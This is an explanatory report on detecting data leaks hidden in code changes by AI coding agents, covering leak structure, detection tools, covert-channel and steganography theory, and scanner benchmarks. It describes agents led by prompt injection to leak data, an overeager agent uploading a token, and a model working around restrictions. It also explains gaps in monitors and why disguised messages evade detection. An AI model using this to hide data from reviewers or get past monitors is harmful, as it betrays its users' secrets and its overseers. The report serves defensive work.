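# Detecting data leaks hidden in code changes written by AI agents

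## How a code change can leak data, and how detectors are scored

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read a software project, edit its files, run commands and submit the finished work. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of its permitted place. Coding agents create a risk of exfiltration because they read a company's passwords, access keys and customer records, and also write code that the company will later run. The leaking code can be hidden in a change that otherwise does what the developer asked for, and whoever guards the data has to find that change among thousands of harmless ones.

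Developers see an agent's work mostly as a diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. A pull request is a proposed change, with a title and a description, submitted for review before it is merged into the project. How much else a person sees depends on how much freedom the agent has. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, distinguish six levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, the agent proposes edits and a developer approves each diff. At level 3, it also runs commands while the developer supervises the session. At level 4, it plans, writes, tests and submits by itself, and a person approves only the result, such as a pull request. The levels describe a way of working, so the same agent can run at level 2 on a laptop and at level 4 in the cloud.

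Agents have access to secrets (data that must not leave their permitted place) mainly because they inherit them from the developer's machine. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) writes that such a machine typically holds a key for remote logins, a token for the code host, a cloud profile, and a token for publishing packages. These are bearer secrets, so anyone with a copy can use them from any machine. Agents need some of this access to do their work, such as a database for testing a repaired query, but much of it is for convenience. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors between agents and outside tools, in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access.

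Build servers, the machines that automatically compile and test each change, hold even more secrets. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns that review bots and build jobs act on the content of pull requests while they have access to an organisation's secrets.

### The three parts of a leak

A secret can leak through a code change in two ways. In the simpler case, the diff contains the secret itself, such as a key that an agent pasted in to get an example working, and the leak happens as soon as the wrong people can see the pull request. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which an attacker planted text in a public repository, and an agent that read it copied material from the user's private repositories into a pull request that anyone could see. In the harder case, the diff contains no secret, only code that will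 fetch one and send it away when it runs, so searching the diff for anything resembling a password finds nothing.

Such code has up to three parts that a defender can look for:

- code that reaches a secret, by reading it from a file, a database, memory or the settings that the operating system passes to a program
- code that changes the secret's form, for example by encoding or encrypting it
- code that carries it out, over the network or into a place that outsiders can read.

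The 2025 attack on tj-actions, a widely used component for build servers, had all of them. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues write in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that the added code took secrets from the build machine's memory, encoded them and printed them to the build log.

There are theoretical limits on how well any detector can recognise disguised data, but a more basic difficulty is that each step of a leak is ordinary by itself. Programs routinely read keys to log in, encode data to store it, and send network requests. A leak combines these steps with a destination that should not receive the data, and a reviewer often cannot judge the destination from the diff alone.

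The parts of a leak can also be added in separate changes. Jha and colleagues note that AI-written monitoring code may log whole requests and responses, which exposes tokens, cookies and personal data. If the program already handled those tokens, the only new part is the log line, which records the data unaltered and looks like good engineering practice.

OWASP lists build scripts, package scripts and workflow files among the files that run automatically during a build, installation or test. If a project tests pull requests before merging them, code in one of these files can leak data while the reviewer is still reading the change.

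### Means of detection

In human diff review, a developer reads the changed lines and decides whether to accept them. The developer may know what the change was for, but OWASP says this knowledge can also mislead reviewers, who focus on the requested change and miss edits outside it. OWASP calls this the most common review failure with coding agents.

Secret scanners search code for strings that look like passwords or keys, while data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect stored or outgoing data for sensitive content and block or report it. What these tools catch depends on where they run and what the data looks like there. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that existing scanners do not cover credentials passing through an agent's written instructions, printed output or environment settings.

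Taint tracking is program analysis that marks sensitive data at its source and follows it to the points where it could leave. It directly checks whether a secret that the code accesses could get out, but only if someone has specified the sources and exits.

An AI reviewer is a language model that classifies code changes as harmful or harmless. Lamb and colleagues built one for Datadog, a monitoring software company, because conventional analysis tools mainly catch known bad patterns and cannot assess what a change is meant to do.

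An action monitor is a model that evaluates an agent's commands and network requests, before or after they run. It can stop an agent from sending out a secret directly, but it may never examine a leak that the agent writes into a source file.

That last gap exists in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a model-based classifier replaces the agent's permission prompts. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. Edits to files inside the project skip it, partly to save time and partly because developers can review them later through version control. Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This design leaves leaks written into the project's own code to be caught by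 the person or tool that reviews the diff.

### Four causes

Leaks that look alike in a diff can have different origins. An outside attacker may have stolen an account. In the tj-actions case, the attacker used a stolen access token and made the change look like the work of a familiar update bot. Such an attack doesn't require any agent to misbehave, but as agents write more changes, attackers have more to hide theirs among.

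An agent may also be acting on planted instructions. Prompt injection occurs when a model reads text controlled by an adversary and treats it as an instruction. The text can sit in a bug report, a review comment, a README file, an error message or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the project's private systems. Jha and colleagues attribute the weakness to agents combining the developer's request, retrieved files and tool output into one sequence of text, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. Filtering is especially hard in software projects because legitimate documentation contains many instructions, such as the commands for installing a package. The results of defences were mixed as of August 2026. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that a commissioned test of 72 scenarios recorded no successful injection, while an outside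 researcher succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

Agents can also leak data by accident. Anthropic separates overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. Its incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents and people accidentally expose data in ordinary projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents, found hard-coded credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.

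The remaining possibility is a model that pursues its own aim. Anthropic had not seen this in practice as of March 2026, though it tests each model for it. People disagree about how to distinguish this from an accident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model worked around restrictions to finish its assigned tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, calls the model severely misaligned, arguing that its goals overrode its instructions. The behaviour could equally be classed as overstepping, since the goals came from the user.

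A defender can block the action without settling that argument. Anthropic likewise says that the defence against every cause on its list is to stop the dangerous action. Secret scanners, DLP and taint tracking also work without regard to motive, but motive indirectly affects how well they work. Accidental leaks are usually undisguised, whereas an attacker, or an agent working against its users, has a reason to change the data's form. A scanner's success at finding forgotten keys is therefore weak evidence that it will catch deliberate leaks.

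Other detectors depend directly on the cause of a leak. For example, checks on the author work best against strangers. *From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues) describes a later version of Datadog's reviewer that looks up an author's account history and affiliation. In one attack, it noted that the account was seven days old and had no followers. The same check provides little evidence when a misled agent submits code under a trusted developer's name. Ganesan observes that services often cannot tell an agent's actions from its owner's.

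Filters that scan incoming text for planted instructions address only prompt injection. Some monitors also read an agent's reasoning, the working notes that a model produces before it acts. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one that examines both reasoning and tool use after a session ends. Reading the reasoning can reveal an agent's intent, but it doesn't help against a human attacker who types the code himself, and Anthropic finds overeager agents tricky to catch because they show no hostile reasoning.

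*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human inspection with agents, but concedes that a reviewer from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code may share its blind spots, and that code under review can contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. It recommends several independent reviewers, possibly on different models. Independence is the main requirement when the concern is that the authoring model has aims of its own. A trusted monitor is a reviewer or other monitor built on a model that its operators believe does not share the aims of the agent it watches.

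### False alarms, misses and precision

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through, so a detector that catches 90% of leaks has a miss rate of 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. A miss rate means little by itself, because a detector can get a miss rate of zero by flagging every item.

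Precision depends on something outside the detector, namely the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. Write $b$ for the base rate, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Among all items, a share $b(1-m)$ is harmful and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first as a fraction of both together, which is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms:

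$$\text{precision} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

If a company has 10,000 pull requests a week and one of them is harmful, a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests raises an average of 0.9 correct alarms a week. The number of false alarms from the other 9,999 requests depends entirely on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 1 | 47% |
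| 0.03% | about 3 | 23% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 8% |
| 1% | about 100 | 0.9% |

The volume and the 0.03% rate are close to Lamb and colleagues' figures for Datadog. The rate of one harmful request a week is an assumption, and a high one for most companies. If there were only one a year, the detector with the 0.03% rate would raise about 156 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones a year, and its precision would fall to 0.6%.

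Catching more leaks barely improves precision. If the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate caught every leak, its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belonged to an attack. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of alarms would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowered that only to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 lowered it to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

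Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He expected low precision to teach staff to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. A precision of 23% is already poor by that standard. But three false alarms a week is a small workload, and a team that knows how rare leaks are might well keep reading the alarms.

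Because precision in this formula depends on how common harmful changes are, a detector's precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to its precision in use. On a test set in which half the changes are harmful, a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 99%. At the company above, fewer than one in a hundred of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of that company's pull requests correctly.

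Accidental leaks are an easier target in this respect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that 0.9% of agents' pull requests contain a hard-coded credential. At that rate, a detector with the same 90% catch rate and 1% false-positive rate reaches a precision of 45%. A tool can therefore be useful against careless mistakes but still give a security team too many false alarms when its target is a rare deliberate leak.

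Two further things to check in a published false alarm rate are the unit of counting and the size of the test. If a rate of 0.5% applies to single commands, an agent that runs 200 commands in a session will trigger one false alarm per session on average. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless changes, the test rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The company with 10,000 pull requests could still get about 30 false alarms a week.

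## What theory says about finding hidden messages

False-positive and miss rates describe one detector on one set of changes. Older theory covers what any detector could achieve. It includes research on confinement, which concerns programs that handle a secret and may pass it on when they run. It also includes research on steganography, which means hiding a message's existence inside innocent-looking material that everyone can see, such as the text of a diff.

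### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. An operating system can stop the service from reading anything except the data the customer hands over. Stopping the service from passing that data to the program's owner is harder, and Lampson named this the confinement problem. Wrong output gives the customer evidence that the service did its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

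Confinement is hard because any useful program has effects that others can observe. A service given private data could write the data to a file that the service's owner reads later, or send the owner a message. It could encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program can measure the slowdown. This last channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding will get information through any nonzero effect on the system, however small.

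Of Lampson's channels, the bill is the most like a pull request. An agent has to deliver the pull request and other people have to read it, so closing this channel would mean giving up the work. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Cutting it to zero would require the customer to determine the bill, a principle he called masking. He thought this was less absurd than it sounds because industrial purchase orders work the same way. Masking works poorly for code, however, because a developer who determined every character of a pull request would not need the agent.

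Lampson also gave a rule that guarantees confinement by forbidding the program to call any other program. He considered it impractical, and a coding agent that installs packages, runs tests and opens web pages is far from meeting it. Under his weaker rule, a confined program may call others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The trusted programs, such as the operating system, must then block every channel, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the easier option of limiting how much data the channels can carry.

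### Ranking channels by speed

Lampson used "covert channel" only for things not intended to carry information. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating secure computers, uses the term more broadly. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* applies it to any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. The section distinguishes storage channels, in which one process writes to a place that another can read, from timing channels, in which one process changes its use of shared resources so that another observes a change in response time. On a build server, a log file could serve as a storage channel and the duration of a build as a timing channel.

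The guideline ranks channels by bandwidth, the amount of data they can carry per second. It classifies rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings. It recommends that, wherever possible, administrators be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. The guideline allows slow channels because many methods of reducing a channel's bandwidth also slow the system for legitimate users.

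Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, lists four possible responses to a covert channel, which are to eliminate it, limit its bandwidth, audit its use or ignore it. Limiting bandwidth can have little effect on performance. Many systems numbered new processes consecutively, which gave programs a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random reduced the channel to a negligible rate with almost no loss of performance. Making the clock that programs can read less precise slowed one system by 5–6%.

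Gligor was less satisfied with the thresholds, because the harm a slow channel does depends on what it carries. One of his examples is a collection of up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" mark, would leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. He considered that threat negligible. His other example is a 64-bit encryption key that stays valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to disregard under the guideline, would leak the whole key in under 11 minutes. For that system Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that leaking the key would take at least as long as the session.

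Most of the secrets a coding agent can reach are small enough to leak through a slow channel. A customer database is large, but an access token is a short string, and many tokens stay valid for months. Tolerating slow channels is therefore reasonable for bulk data, but it leaves credentials poorly protected unless they expire quickly.

Gligor notes that auditors generally cannot tell from an audit trail what information went through a channel, because the sender can encrypt the data first. They may not even be able to tell that anyone used the channel, because the same system operations serve both innocent and covert purposes. Reviewers of diffs have a similar difficulty, because the steps that make up a leak are also routine.

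Gligor also says that analysing covert channels makes no sense on systems where programs inherit their user's permissions. A malicious program on such a system can release the user's data through ordinary, permitted operations, so it doesn't need a covert channel. A coding agent on a developer's laptop usually inherits the developer's permissions in this way. If a company lets its agents contact any web address, it gains little from checking whether they leak data through the timing of builds.

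Few organisations now have to do this kind of analysis. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the relevant control from the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards institute. Under this control, organisations identify potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. None of the catalogue's baselines includes the control, not even the one for high-impact systems.

### Noninterference

Listing channels always leaves open whether the list is complete. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) avoided needing a list in *Security Policies and Security Models* by defining what an observer must be unable to notice. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

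In symbols, let $w$ be a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence after deleting every command from group $G$, and let $\text{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after the system has run $w$. Then $G$ does not interfere with group $G'$ if, for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$,

$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(p_G(w))$$

In other words, the members of $G'$ would see exactly the same thing if $G$ had never touched the system.

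Later researchers adapted the definition to single programs by dividing a program's data into secret and public. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives the usual version. Run the program twice, from starting points that agree on all public data but may differ in their secrets. If both runs finish, their public results must agree. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, write this for a program $C$ and any two inputs $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

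$$s_1 =_L s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; C(s_1) \approx_L C(s_2)$$

where $=_L$ means that the inputs agree on their public ("low") part, and $\approx_L$ means that an observer cannot tell the two results apart.

The definition compares runs, so a single run cannot show that it is met. An action monitor may see a key leave in plain form, but if the output looks like noise, one run does not show whether another key would have changed it. Smith makes the same point about watching a program's output, which the program can easily disguise. A defender can partly overcome this limit by running the new code several times with different dummy secrets. If the visible output changes while everything else is held fixed, it depends on the secret. If the output stays the same, the code may still leak under inputs or conditions the defender did not try.

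No tool can determine for every program whether it leaks a secret. Dam's *Decidability and Proof Systems for Language-Based Noninterference Relations* proves this for several common definitions of noninterference, by a reduction from the question of whether a program ever finishes. For any program $P$ that has nothing to do with the secret, one can build a larger program that first runs $P$ and then copies the secret to a public place. The larger program leaks if and only if $P$ can finish, so a perfect leak checker could be used to determine whether any program can finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

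This rules out only checkers that are always right and always give an answer. A useful checker can still reject every program it fails to prove safe, though it will raise some false alarms. Dam shows that a stricter form of noninterference, which compares programs step by step, is decidable for a small programming language if the theory of its expressions is decidable. The stricter form rejects some programs that are harmless when run alone, such as one that puts a secret in a public variable and immediately overwrites that variable.

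Limiting the kind of system also makes checking easier. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, shows that a computer can check Goguen and Meseguer's condition in polynomial time if the system has a finite number of states. *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties* shows that a related family of conditions becomes undecidable for pushdown systems, which add an unlimited stack that can model nested procedure calls. Real computers have finite memory, but each added bit doubles the number of possible states, so a method that must visit every state is impractical for a whole application.

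Even a perfect checker for noninterference would reject much ordinary software, because noninterference forbids any flow of secret information into public output. Smith points out that a password checker reveals a little about the password each time it rejects a guess, and that published census totals depend on private answers. Encrypted text also depends on the original text. Programmers need exceptions for such cases, but Smith finds it difficult to allow small leaks without letting a malicious program leak too much.

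The same problem arises when a coding agent tests a repaired query on a live customer database and adjusts its code to the result. The code then depends on private data, even if the agent didn't intend to leak anything. The surest way to stop an agent's pull request from depending on a secret is to keep the secret from the agent, for instance by giving it a test database with invented customers. This protects only the text of the change, because the merged code may still reach the real data when it runs.

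### The prisoners' problem

The standard story in steganography comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through a warden, who will cut them off if he sees anything that looks like a cipher. They have to write letters that look innocent but still carry the plan. The warden only has to decide whether a letter contains a plan; he doesn't need to decode it. In a software project, the diff is the letter, the reviewer is the warden, and the second prisoner is an outsider who can read the repository.

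Simmons found that authentication codes, the extra bits that prove a message is genuine, can carry hidden messages. He summarises the result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If a system attaches $r$ bits of authentication, conspirators can use $\ell$ of them (fewer than $r$) for a hidden message, leaving $r - \ell$ bits to authenticate the visible message, which stays the same. Under conditions he calls quite reasonable, detecting that the hidden channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography.

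Software projects also contain many strings that look random, such as checksums and signatures, and a reviewer can't tell by eye whether one hides a message. A tool can recompute a checksum from its file, so there is no room for a message in the checksum itself. But some signature schemes include a random component that nobody but the signer can recompute, and a message could be hidden there.

### A limit on every detector

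The cryptographer Christian Cachin's information-theoretic model turns the warden's decision into a statistical test. Let $P_C$ be the probability distribution of innocent items, called covers, and $P_S$ the distribution of items that carry a hidden message. The model measures the difference between them by relative entropy, in bits:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

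If the two distributions are identical, the relative entropy is zero and no test can do better than guessing. A hiding method is $\varepsilon$-secure if the relative entropy is at most $\varepsilon$.

A detector reduces each item to one of two outcomes, alarm or no alarm. With a false-positive rate of $f$ and a miss rate of $m$, innocent items raise an alarm with probability $f$, and message-bearing items with probability $1-m$. Processing data can never increase the relative entropy between two distributions, so the difference between the outcomes cannot exceed the difference between the items themselves:

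$$f \log_2 \frac{f}{1-m} + (1-f)\log_2 \frac{1-f}{m} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The case of zero false alarms is the easiest to work out. With $f = 0$, the first term vanishes and the second becomes $\log_2(1/m)$. So $\log_2(1/m) \le \varepsilon$, which gives

$$m \ge 2^{-\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that half of the changes that carry hidden messages contain an oddity that never occurs in innocent code, and the other half have the same distribution as innocent changes. Every innocent change is then half as likely under $P_S$ as under $P_C$, so the relative entropy is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. A detector with no false alarms can flag only changes with the oddity, so it misses half of the messages, which equals the minimum miss rate of $2^{-1}$.

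Allowing a few false alarms barely changes the result. The table gives the lowest miss rate that the bound permits.

| Relative entropy $\varepsilon$ | No false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.1 bits | 93.3% | 92.8% | 90.2% |
| 1 bit | 50.0% | 49.6% | 47.2% |
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

The left-hand columns matter most in practice. Harmful changes are so rare that a detector is only practical to use if its false-alarm rate is close to zero, and at that rate a well-disguised message nearly always gets through.

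These figures are for a single item. Over many independent items, the relative entropies add up. If a sender hides data in 100 changes, each with a relative entropy of 0.01 bits, the total is 1 bit, and a detector that examines the whole series without false alarms could in principle miss as few as 50% of such series. With 1,000 changes, the minimum miss rate falls to about 0.1%. Keeping an agent's past changes and testing them together may therefore reveal leaks that could not be found by reviewing each change separately. This works against a slow leak of a large database, but a short key may have leaked completely after a few changes.

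The bound holds even for a warden with unlimited computing power. The theory is more discouraging for realistic wardens, whose computing power is limited. Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, some hiding methods produce messages that no efficient detector can distinguish from innocent communication. The proof assumes that the sender can sample from the distribution of innocent communication.

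### Reducing capacity without detecting anything

A warden may also alter the letters. During the Second World War, US postal censors shifted the hands of watches in the mail and reworded telegrams in case these details carried a hidden message. They did not need to know which telegrams held one.

Automatic formatters can similarly reduce the room for hidden messages in source code. An author can vary spacing, the order of independent items, names and the wording of comments without changing what the program does. A free choice among $k$ equally plausible options can carry up to $\log_2 k$ bits. Ten items that can go in any order have 3,628,800 possible arrangements, or about 21.8 bits of capacity. If the project's formatter always sorts them, that capacity falls to zero. A formatter raises no alarms, so it creates no false positives for the security team to investigate.

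Ordinary formatters don't change names, the wording of comments or the program's structure, so these can still carry a hidden message. A tool that rewrote them too would leave less room for hidden messages, but it could introduce errors and make the code harder for its maintainers to recognise. Formatting the code at the merge is also too late if outsiders can already read the original pull request. More fundamentally, a formatter preserves what a program does, so if the change contains code that will send a secret out when it runs, the formatted version will send it too.

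Limits on outgoing volume apply to the running program instead. A million customer records of 1,000 bytes each total 8 billion bits. Leaking them through a channel limited to 1,000 bits per second would take about 93 days, which gives defenders time to notice. A 256-bit key would leak through the same channel in about a quarter of a second.

The amount of a key that a channel can usefully leak is the channel's rate multiplied by the time the key stays valid. Gligor used this reasoning to set a limit of 0.002 bits per second for a key that lasts eight hours. If a 256-bit token expires after an hour, a channel must carry about 0.07 bits per second to leak all of it before it expires. Few companies could hold ordinary network traffic to such a rate, so shortening the life of keys and restricting which destinations a program can contact are more realistic than a volume limit alone. The fixed,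 reusable tokens common in connectors for agents are the worst case.

### How far the models fit code review

Cachin's model assumes that the warden knows both distributions exactly, but a code reviewer knows neither. The distribution of normal code differs between projects, depends on the task, and shifts whenever a team adopts a new tool or model. Past changes give an estimate of it, but a poor one for rare events. For instance, confirming a false-positive rate below 0.01% at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 changes without an alarm, and the company would have to be sure that all of them were harmless.

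The bound holds even if the defender doesn't know the distribution of normal code, because it limits the best possible detector, and a detector with less knowledge can only do worse. The assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small is more doubtful. A person who hides data in code usually doesn't know the distribution either, and any habit that departs from it raises the relative entropy. Code is also more constrained than a letter, since it has to run, pass its tests and fit the stated task. The assumption is more plausible for an AI agent, because a language model already produces text by sampling from a probability distribution. The theory doesn't determine how small $\varepsilon$ is for real attempts, so it has to be measured.

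Unlike the warden in the prison story, who doesn't know what the prisoners' plan says, a company often knows the exact value of the key it wants to protect. It can search every diff and outgoing request for that value. But it doesn't know what form the key will be in by then, and an encrypted copy shares no recognisable string with the original.

The prison model also fits only one of the two ways a change can leak data, which is by hiding it in the text of the diff. A reviewer can understand every line of such a diff and still miss the message. The other way is to add code that will leak a secret later. A reviewer who fully understood the program and its surroundings would find this leak, because it is part of what the program does. The relevant limit here is the undecidability result, which concerns methods that must work for all programs. A team doesn't need such a method, so it can refuse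 to merge code that is too tangled to analyse. Whether that is practical depends on how many harmless changes the team would have to send back.

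## Benchmarks of secret scanners and data loss prevention tools

Secret scanners and data loss prevention (DLP) tools compare text with a description of the data a company wants to protect. Published tests nearly always use secrets in their usual form, so the scores mostly measure how well the tools catch accidental leaks.

### How a secret scanner works

Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, and a scanner stores a text pattern for each format it supports. Matches are usually right, but *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) found that a rule for keys from the payment company Stripe also matches a dummy key with only ones after the prefix. Companies that issue keys can make them easier to recognise. GitHub, the most widely used code host, changed the format of its tokens for this reason (GitHub, 2022).

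Ordinary passwords have no fixed format, so some scanners look for strings that seem random. They usually measure randomness by Shannon entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of a string's characters that are the character $c$, the entropy in bits per character is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The made-up string "k7Qx2mZp" has eight different characters, each with a share of 1/8, so its entropy is $8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 3$ bits. The letter s occurs twice in "password", which lowers its entropy to 2.75 bits. But "keyboard" also has eight different characters, so its entropy is also 3 bits. Entropy depends only on how often each character occurs, not on whether the characters form a word.

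Longer strings don't solve the problem. Basak and colleagues compare a random-looking 47-character string with the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString". By the formula above, the string scores 4.12 bits and the phrase 4.09 (the paper has the order reversed), so no practical threshold separates them. Scanners that rely on entropy also flag many commit IDs, the long codes that identify each saved version of a project.

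Scanners can also reduce false alarms by requiring a related word near the string. A key for the fitness service Strava is 40 letters and digits, so a scanner may report one only if "strava" appears within 40 characters of it. This method can still produce false alarms. TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, mistook part of a web address in the documentation of GitLab, another code host, for a GitLab token because it had the right length and the word "gitlab" was nearby. The method can also miss real keys. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* (2025) describes scanners that missed live keys in public repositories because of their rules about nearby words and about the characters that may border a key.

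A scanner can also check whether a key is live by using it in a harmless request to the service that issued it. In Basak and colleagues' test, this check raised TruffleHog's precision from 6% to 90% and cut its alerts from over 90,000 to 611. Correct alerts also fell, from about 5,400 to about 550. Much of that loss may not matter, since a revoked key no longer grants access. But TruffleHog also drops a live key if it cannot reach the service, and a scanner outside the company's network usually can't test a password for an internal database.

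### How DLP tools match data

DLP tools cover more kinds of data than secret scanners, including customer records and confidential documents. Their simplest method is again to match a pattern, such as 16 digits for a payment card. Card numbers include a check digit, and a tool that recomputes it can reject about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers.

Exact matching checks outgoing text for values from the company's own records. The tool calculates a hash, a short code derived from the data, for each protected value, such as every customer's surname and account number. It then hashes the values in the outgoing text and looks for matches. To avoid an alarm for every common surname, it can require matches on two or more fields from the same record. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the tool has to remove small differences, such as spaces and hyphens, before hashing. It will miss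 an encoded account number unless it decodes the number first.

A tool can detect leaks of confidential documents by storing fingerprints of them. It splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, ten words, hashes the runs, and raises an alarm if an outgoing text shares enough of the hashes. Changing one word affects at most ten runs, so a lightly edited excerpt still matches. Encrypting the text changes every run, so it no longer matches.

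The data a tool can read depends on where it runs. A tool on a developer's computer can inspect data before an application encrypts and sends it. A tool at the network exit covers every machine in the office, but it can't read encrypted traffic unless the company routes it through a gateway that decrypts it. An agent that runs in a vendor's cloud may bypass both tools. A tool in the repository can read the text of each change, whichever machine it came from, but not the data that the merged program later sends.

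GitHub now scans for secrets at several of these points. *GitHub adds 37 new secret detectors in March* (2026) lists checks that run inside coding agents, when a developer uploads (pushes) code, and after the code is in the repository. In November 2026, GitHub also began scanning build logs for known key formats after a build finishes (GitHub, 2026). This would help catch a key that a build script prints by accident. In the tj-actions attack, however, the malicious code encoded the secrets before printing them, and an encoded key doesn't match a known format unless the scanner decodes it.

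### Comparative tests

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on SecretBench, a benchmark made from 818 public GitHub repositories. Its builders labelled 97,479 candidate strings by hand and judged 15,084 to be real secrets, of which 4,457 were distinct. In the table, recall is the share of distinct secrets that a tool reported anywhere in the right repository, or one minus the miss rate.

| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
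|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub secret scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog, no live check | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

No tool scored well on both precision and recall. GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) cites this study for the claim that its scanner has the industry's highest precision. The scanner did have the highest precision of the nine tools tested, but it missed 64% of the distinct secrets.

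Gitleaks' recall of 88% is probably too high, because the candidate secrets in SecretBench were collected with Gitleaks and TruffleHog. The benchmark is therefore likely to lack secrets that neither tool could detect, and the true miss rates of all nine tools may be higher than the table shows.

Detection rates also varied widely by kind of secret. Gitleaks found 99% of distinct private keys but only 41% of database and server addresses containing credentials, while TruffleHog found 59% of the keys and 98% of the addresses. A team can therefore do better than the average rates by choosing a tool that suits the kinds of secret in its own projects. ggshield missed some secrets because it skipped web pages to avoid false alarms, although web pages were among the five file types with the most secrets.

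Scanners can improve both precision and recall by checking how a program uses a string. *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a tool that finds database passwords by following them to the functions that open a database connection. On 2,114 database secrets from 188 repositories, the tool reached 92% precision and 90% recall. The nine scanners from the earlier study all had precision below 50% and recall below 41% on the same data. The comparison favors the new tool, which handles only four kinds of database, but it suggests that many of the older scanners' errors come from relying on text patterns.

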